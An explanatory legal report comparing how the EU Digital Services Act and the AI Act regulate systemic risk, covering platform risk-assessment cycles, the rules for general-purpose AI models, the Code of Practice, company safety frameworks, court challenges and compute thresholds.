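# Systemic risk in EU law: from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

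## Two EU laws that regulate "systemic risk"

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022 to govern online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. It adopted the AI Act in June 2024 to govern AI products and the models inside them. Each law places a few extra duties on a small number of companies, chiefly to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these duties and can fine companies that neglect them. The DSA applies to platforms that serve people in the EU, and the AI Act applies to models whose makers offer them there, even if the company is based elsewhere.

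The DSA imposes duties in layers. All hosting services must give people a way to report illegal content. Online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must also handle complaints, label advertisements and explain their recommender systems (the software that chooses what a user sees next). The top layer covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The DSA names the two separately, but their systemic risk duties are the same, so this report calls both "very large platforms".

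The EU legislature explained the top layer in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 75 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022) cites these services' role in public debate, trade and the spread of information. Recital 76 adds that very large services may cause societal risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, so their providers should bear the highest standard of care. Recital 79 states that companies that depend on advertising generally design their services to suit that business model, and that the design can harm society.

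Most of the AI Act resembles product safety law. It bans some practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. Chapter V, however, covers general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fits into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name is the provider, and a company that builds an AI product on another company's model is a downstream provider. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU for distribution or use, whether for money or free of charge.

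All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the AI Act, and providers of the most capable ones, the systemic-risk models, have more. According to recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in every downstream product built on it. The "systemic-risk" category is largely unrelated to the "high-risk" one. An AI system is high-risk because of its intended use, whereas a model is classified as systemic-risk mainly because of what it can do.

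### What the term means

"Systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that trouble at one institution or in one market spreads until the financial system stops functioning and the wider economy suffers. A failing bank may default on its lenders, sell assets so cheaply that other institutions' holdings lose value, and cause panicked depositors to withdraw their money from sound banks. The standard example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. In 2010 the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor such risks. Its founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Financial regulators also single out a top tier of institutions. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, has listed the "global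 systemically important banks", which must hold extra capital.

The AI Act defines systemic risk separately, in Article 3(65). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, gives the definition as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...". The risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, from the provider through downstream providers to the people who use their products.

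The AI Act's definition of systemic risk depends on two others. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)), so the standard rises as the technology advances. "Risk" means the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (Article 3(2)).

There is no such definition in the DSA, as the CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, points out in its comparison of the two laws. Article 34(1) instead lists four categories of systemic risk that every very large platform must assess:

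- the dissemination of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on the exercise of fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The Article introduces this list with the word "include", and providers must assess "any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service.

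### The yearly cycle for very large platforms

The cycle begins with designation under Article 33. Platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months, and the Commission designates a service based on those figures or other information it holds. If it relies on other information, it must give the provider ten working days to comment. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider, and they end only if the service stays below the user threshold for a full year.

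Within those four months, the provider must complete its first risk assessment under Article 34. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches any function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The provider must examine how its recommender and moderation systems, its terms and conditions and their enforcement, its selection of advertisements, and its handling of data affect each risk. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people a harm could affect and whether it could be reversed when weighing the risks. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national regulator on request.

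Article 35 then requires the provider to adopt mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that fit the specific risks it has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, including redesigning an interface, changing the terms of service, handling reports of illegal content faster, testing and adapting the recommender system, and introducing age verification. The provider must pay particular attention to how a measure affects fundamental rights, since a crude filter against illegal posts would also remove lawful ones. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit, must also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks and of good practice in reducing them, such as its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

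Article 37 requires the provider to pay for an independent audit once a year. The audit covers the provider's risk assessment and mitigation, its compliance with the rest of the DSA's due diligence rules, and any commitments it has made under a DSA code of conduct, a voluntary code on a particular problem such as disinformation. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is "positive with comments" or "negative", the auditor also makes recommendations, and the provider has one month to explain in an audit implementation report what it has done about them or why it has not followed them.

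The last step is publication. Article 42 requires the provider to send its national regulator and the Commission the results of its risk assessment, a description of its mitigation measures, the audit report and the audit implementation report. The provider must publish all of these within three months of receiving the audit report, but may cut confidential or sensitive passages from the public version.

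The first cycle took about 19 months from designation to publication. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their providers had to complete a first risk assessment by the end of August. The audits covered the following year. The first reports came out in November 2024, about 15 months after the assessments they described were due.

### The chain of duties for general-purpose AI models

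Under the AI Act, the first step is to classify the model. Under Article 51, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the computation used in training passes a set amount. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose AI.

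Under Article 52, the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model itself if the provider fails to notify. It must also keep a public list of systemic-risk models. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

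Article 53 contains the duties that fall on every provider of a general-purpose model. There are four:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations;
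- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and architecture public are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

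Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm or break its own rules. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use, including the sources of those risks. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lastly, they must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack and theft.

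Article 55 is barely a page long and does not specify how often a provider must assess systemic risk or what a finished assessment looks like. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the AI Code), which providers may rely on to show that they comply.

### When the rules began to apply

The DSA's systemic risk duties have applied to the first very large platforms since the end of August 2023, and apply to later ones four months after they are notified of their designation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the model duties for the first year, because its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines date from 2 August 2026.

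A few days before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive amendment to the Act. It is meant to make the Act easier to apply, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It postpones the requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

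The postponement does not extend to general-purpose models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which Articles 51, 53 and 55 are the same as in 2024. The amendments do change the Commission's role. It can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and now only assesses whether the code is adequate. It also supervises, under the AI Act, AI systems that form part of a very large platform. According to recital 32 of the amending regulation, the assessment of such systems starts from the platform's risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the DSA.

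| Step | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Commission designates by number of users (Art. 33) | High-impact capabilities or Commission decision (Art. 51) |
| Notice to the regulator | Provider publishes user numbers every six months (Art. 24) | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks (Art. 52) |
| Meaning of systemic risk | No definition; four categories (Art. 34) | Definition in Art. 3(65) |
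| Assessment | Yearly, and before critical new functions (Art. 34) | Model evaluation and risk assessment; no interval in the Act (Art. 55) |
| Mitigation | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Art. 35) | Mitigation of systemic risks at EU level (Art. 55) |
| Incidents and security | No separate step in the cycle | Incident reports and cybersecurity (Art. 55) |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year (Art. 37) | No yearly audit in the Act |
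| Publication | Assessment, mitigation and audit reports (Art. 42) | Commission's list of models (Art. 52); provider's training summary (Art. 53) |
| Supervisor | Commission | Commission, through the AI Office |
| Start | End of August 2023 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

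## What the AI Act took from the DSA and what it took from AI companies' safety policies

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use and contained no duties for general-purpose models. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that companies supplying "pre-trained models" appeared only in a recital, among the third parties that should cooperate with the makers of AI systems. The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for a single task such as classifying images. The rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V came out of later negotiations. They resemble the DSA in some respects and, in others, the safety policies that AI companies had begun to write for themselves.

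### How the model rules entered the Act

National governments negotiate in the Council, under a presidency that rotates every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. The French presidency of 2022 instead extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers use for high-risk purposes. The Council kept this approach in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, but left the details to a later Commission act because the governments disagreed about them. A provider could have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

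OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier. The European Parliament was working more slowly and had time to react. Its position of June 2023 directly addressed "foundation models", a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. It would have required their developers to work with independent experts to identify and reduce the harm a model might do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and to document any risk they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the model so that it did not produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

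Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission then met in closed talks known as trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, proposed tiered rules, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the talks made progress until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against the plan under pressure from domestic AI companies.

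The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act itself. They called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Reuters in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to follow a code, but the law would not dictate its content. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that the governments also wanted no penalties at first and compulsory "model cards", which are short documents that describe a model.

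The Commission answered with a compromise that, in Taylor Wessing's view, kept the tiers but weakened the rules. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. They published no record of the talks, so there is no official account of how the systemic-risk tier or the codes of practice came into the text, and Kutterer had to work from a draft of 7 December that a news service had leaked. The codes probably go back to the three governments' paper, since neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed them. The governments lost on the main point, because the Act includes the duties and the Commission can fine companies that breach them.

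### The resemblance to the DSA

Kutterer reads the AI Act's model rules as following the structure of the DSA, with general duties for every provider and heavier ones for a top tier. Both laws protect broad interests such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. Under both, a company in the top tier assesses its own risks and chooses its own measures, codes supply some of the detail, and the Commission is the only supervisor.

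Some legal scholarship treats the two regimes as a single regulatory model because they share a combination of features that is rare in EU law. Under both laws, the few companies whose services or models affect society most make the first judgement on risks to civic discourse or to "society as a whole". These risks have no agreed measure, and people disagree about them for political reasons. The companies then answer directly to the Commission, which is advised by boards of national representatives. Laws on chemicals, product safety and bank solvency also make companies manage risks, and the Commission has long had direct powers over companies in competition law, but the harms in those fields are easier to measure. The scholarship makes this comparison as part of a constitutional argument that the EU legislature may not hand such political choices to companies.

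The clearest textual evidence that the legislature had the DSA in mind is recital 118 of the AI Act, on general-purpose models built into very large platforms that fall under the DSA's risk management rules. Under the recital, a provider who follows those rules is presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Similarities between the two laws would not prove that the model rules came from the DSA, but the argument does not depend on where they came from.

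The remaining evidence for borrowing is mostly similar wording and structure, and several of the shared features could have come from elsewhere. Parliament's text of June 2023 already covered fundamental rights and democracy and required developers to assess their own models, as EU product safety law often requires of manufacturers. The AI Act's article on codes of practice resembles the General Data Protection Regulation's article on codes of conduct about as closely as it resembles the DSA's. The provider's right to argue that its model presents no systemic risk has a closer precedent in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for "gatekeeper" platforms. Under the DSA, a company that disputes its designation has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did.

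Some scholars wanted to regulate models under the DSA. Kutterer answers that the DSA governs intermediaries, which have relatively little control over what their users post, whereas a model's developer chooses its training data. She does see a similarity between content moderation and developers' safeguards on their models, since both try to catch harmful material before it spreads.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, which would fit easily into a platform's risk report. The recital also lists risks that would not fit easily there, such as help with developing weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. These concerns came from research on the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models.

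### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both are company safety frameworks, policies in which a developer links dangerous capability levels to safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the signatories pledged to test models before deployment, invest in safety research and stop development if they could not guarantee safety. The commitments were voluntary and included no oversight.

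A typical framework works in four steps, which Anthropic's policy illustrates:

1. The company describes a dangerous capability before any of its models has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. It tests its models for that capability at set points. The October 2024 version of the policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training.
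3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. For the weapons threshold these include classifiers that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model.
4. The company decides whether to proceed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

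The DSA has no equivalent of the fourth step. A very large platform stays online while its provider assesses and reduces the risks. The provider must assess a critical new function before launching it, but the DSA does not require it to set a level of risk at which it would hold the function back.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the company frameworks a foundation for the AI Act and for the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which seems too strong for the Act itself. Article 55 mentions neither capability thresholds nor a decision on whether to proceed, and both OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments came after the political agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Act does share one idea with frontier safety research. It uses training computation as a sign of dangerous capability, as researchers had proposed in July 2023.

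The frameworks' influence is much easier to see in the AI Code, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Act instructs the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it has a code drawn up. The drafters also held separate workshops with the model providers. In Soder and Prović's view, the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that governments and companies had already accepted elsewhere. The Code is more detailed than those norms, specifying what providers must test, when they must test it and how they must document the tests.

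### The ten commitments of the AI Code

Samwald, Bengio and seven other experts (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its ten commitments cite the parts of the AI Act that they implement. They do not cite the DSA or any company's policy, so the last column below is a judgement based on the commitments' content.

| Commitment | What signatories must do | Closest relative |
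|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a policy for managing systemic risk | Company frameworks |
| 2. Identification | List possible systemic risks and develop scenarios | Both |
| 3. Analysis | Test the model, estimate the risks, monitor it after release | Company frameworks |
| 4. Acceptance | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Company frameworks |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Adopt safeguards that withstand deliberate attack | Both |
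| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access | Company frameworks |
| 7. Model Reports | Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | Both |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility for risk across the company | Both |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report them by fixed deadlines | Neither |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries | DSA |

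The influence of company policies is clearest in Commitments 1 and 4. Soder and Prović state that the required Framework mirrors the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Signatories must divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will reach the next tier. They then compare the model with their criteria, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

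Commitment 3 relies on methods that AI developers use, such as adversarial testing and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the model, much as Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to platform data. Commitment 6 requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders, but exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. The DSA's systemic risk cycle has no comparable security duty.

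Commitment 2 combines the two approaches. Signatories must search for any systemic risk their model might create, which resembles the open-ended duty in Article 34 of the DSA. They must also always assess a few specified risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are standard subjects of company frameworks. Commitment 5, like Article 35 of the DSA, lists example measures, but they are ones AI developers use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or releasing it to vetted users first.

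The Model Report under Commitment 7 serves the same purpose as the risk assessment that a platform sends to the Commission. Much of its content resembles the "system cards" that AI companies publish with new models. Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that system cards already covered a large fraction of the topics in the draft. Unlike a platform's yearly assessment, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office may allow a short delay if it receives an interim version.

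Commitment 8 of the Code has a counterpart in Article 41 of the DSA, which requires an independent compliance function and a yearly review by management. Anthropic's policy similarly creates a Responsible Scaling Officer. But the Code has a board committee oversee risk, a separate executive monitor it and internal auditors check the process, which is ordinary corporate risk management of the kind banks practise.

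Commitment 9 gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines come from neither the DSA nor companies' safety policies. All but the five-day limit match the deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act, which is part of the Act's product safety rules for high-risk systems. Commitment 10 resembles the DSA's duty to publish but is weaker, because signatories need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

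Brundage's estimate of the workload is further evidence that the Code was close to existing practice. He thought that a company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the second draft, and that most of the relevant companies had already voluntarily committed to such steps. He made an exception for a target that, for the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's full capabilities in safety tests should reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The final chapter does not contain that target.

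### When a company weakens its policy

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It cites a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

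Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. In the more likely case of a close race with at least one careless competitor, it does not promise to wait. Anthropic had issued three further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by the end of May 2026, and the April 2026 version still contains the appendix on competitors.

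While the policy now restrains Anthropic less, it requires more disclosure. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it considers the remaining risks justified, and in some cases submit the report to outside reviewers. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

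However, Anthropic has also signed the AI Code, which did not change when the company revised its policy. Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a systemic-risk model only if it has determined that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors press ahead. By signing, Anthropic accepted a duty very close to the pledge it later dropped. The revised policy allows for such duties, under a provision that Anthropic will address stricter or different legal requirements in separate documents.

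How much the duty restrains a signatory depends on the meaning of "acceptable", which the Code's glossary does not define. Signatories write and justify their own criteria. Anthropic's policy now allows for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's models are relatively less dangerous given the risks that other developers' models already create. A signatory might try to use the same argument in its Framework. The Code's wording goes against this argument because it concerns the risks of the model itself, not the model's share of a wider danger. But the wording will matter only if the AI Office is willing to reject a company's criteria.

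Under the Code, whether a signatory complies also depends partly on what its competitors do. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", but many other measures need only be "appropriate", which best practice can satisfy. If several companies relaxed their policies together, this part of the standard could become less strict.

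A company that never signs the Code, or withdraws from it, must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not mention acceptable risk or a pause. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity across the EU. A developer outside the Code therefore has no explicit duty to hold back a model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level, unless the Commission uses its power to restrict or withdraw the model.

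## Deciding who is covered: user numbers or model capability

The extra duties apply only to services and models in the top tier. The DSA's test is how many people use a service, and the AI Act's is what a model can do. Because capability is hard to measure, the AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computation used to train the model.

### Counting a platform's users

The DSA's threshold of 45 million average monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must adjust the threshold so that it remains a tenth. Providers average their monthly user numbers over six months.

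The DSA calls these users "active recipients". Under recital 77, anyone who sees or hears content on a platform counts, even if they have no account and never click on anything. A search engine counts the people who view its results, but not the owners of the websites it indexes. Someone who uses both the app and the website should count once, where possible. Providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission published further guidance on counting in 2023.

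Providers' status therefore normally depends on user numbers they produce themselves, which invites disputes. The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and those of other traders, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It estimated that it had about 30 million platform users, based on the other traders' share of sales. According to eucrim's *GC*, the EU's General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count all of Zalando's visitors, over 83 million people, because the company could not tell which of them had seen other traders' offers.

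The adult website Stripchat also lost a challenge to its December 2023 designation. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that revised figures later put the site below the threshold, but the court held that the Commission could rely on the information it had at the time of designation.

A small difference in user numbers can decide whether a platform falls in the top tier. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated in August 2026, had estimated its average at 46.6 million users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. With 4% fewer users, it would have stayed outside that tier.

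### Amazon's challenge to the threshold

In February 2023, Amazon published a user figure above 45 million for its online shop, and the Commission designated the shop in April. Amazon accepted the count but argued in court that the DSA's threshold violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the challenge in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* on 19 November 2025.

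Amazon mainly argued that marketplaces do not create systemic risks. It contrasted them with banks, which form a global system because their businesses are interconnected. Marketplaces, it said, do not depend on one another or on social networks, so trouble at one does not spread to others. Amazon also argued that the advertisements and customer comments on a marketplace mostly concern its products, and so pose little risk to democracy, public health or freedom of expression.

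In response to the comparison with finance, the court held that the DSA aims to reduce risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, not risks that arise because marketplaces belong to a "system". A marketplace can create such risks to society even if it has no connection with any other platform.

The court cited Amazon's own advertising rules as evidence against it. The rules prohibited political, religious and discriminatory advertisements, among others, and Amazon did not deny that people could use advertisements or comments to spread such material. Amazon also conceded that illegal products could appear on marketplaces, though it thought this more likely on small ones, which have less of a reputation to protect. The court replied that a larger audience lets more people obtain a dangerous product.

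Amazon also argued that, instead of a threshold based only on size, the legislature could have used qualitative criteria, as in telecommunications law, or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA, but concluded that deciding case by case would be slower, costlier and less certain. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost. The court found this sufficient to reject Amazon's argument, since such criteria would have delayed the duties and used up resources the Commission needed for supervision.

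The legislature has broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, so the court in the Amazon case asked only whether this choice was manifestly inappropriate. It found that the legislature could reasonably treat very large marketplaces as capable of causing systemic risks. It did not measure the risks of Amazon's shop or decide that 45 million users was the best threshold.

Scholars disagree about what remains of the comparison with finance. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo reads the judgment as rejecting that comparison. He thinks "systemic" now refers to a risk's scale and impact, not its origin in a system, so connections between companies matter only if they increase the harm. Palumbo welcomes this because lawyers had often used financial regulation to interpret the DSA, although the risks in the two fields are very different.

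In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) replies that the court rejected only one use of the analogy. He agrees that a DSA risk need not spread from company to company. But he argues that the DSA still supervises platforms much as financial law supervises banks: it singles out companies that could do great harm, requires them to act before the harm occurs, and leaves the authorities wide discretion under limited judicial review.

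The two readings are largely compatible, because Palumbo addresses the meaning of the term and Stanescu addresses the method of supervision. The court settled the meaning without discussing the method. Stanescu's comparison is weakest on how the companies are chosen. The DSA uses size alone, whereas the list of global systemically important banks gives size the same weight as each of four other factors, including interconnectedness.

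Both sides have appealed the judgment, and both appeals appear to be pending. Tar (2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission won the case but has appealed too, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission argues that the General Court should not have let Amazon challenge certain DSA provisions in this way.

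### Measuring a model's capability

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it qualifies. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Article 51, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

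Developers can estimate the computation used in the main stage of training with a standard approximation:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Two models that Meta released in 2024, both in its Llama 3.1 family, fall on either side of the threshold:

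- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23

The larger model used nearly four times the threshold amount of training compute, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The smaller one used about a fourteenth of the threshold. A model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which helps it meet the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission.

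The smaller Llama model is still likely to be a general-purpose model with the ordinary duties of Article 53, because the threshold for that category is lower. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's guidelines, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

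A provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52 by showing that its model presents no systemic risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the top tier only if it also presents systemic risk as the Act defines it, because otherwise a model with near-perfect safeguards would qualify just for being advanced. However, the wording of Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities sufficient, and Article 52 treats a harmless but highly capable model as an exception that the provider must prove. The Commission therefore probably does not have to demonstrate systemic risk before applying the extra duties.

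When it designates a model itself, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. They include:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- performance on benchmarks, autonomy, and the tools the model can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users.

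The AI Act therefore also considers reach, but it counts businesses rather than people, as the DSA does. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It sets no equivalent figure for end users. Hacker and colleagues describe the DSA's concern as the "horizontal" spread of risk among users and the AI Act's as "vertical" spread into the products that companies build on a model. The threshold of 10,000 businesses is far lower than the DSA's 45 million people, but each business might serve many customers of its own.

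The 10,000-user presumption applies only to general-purpose models. It is one criterion the Commission must weigh in deciding whether a model is a systemic-risk model, and meeting it is not enough by itself.

### ChatGPT under both laws

One company can meet both tests, because the DSA covers services and the AI Act covers models. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

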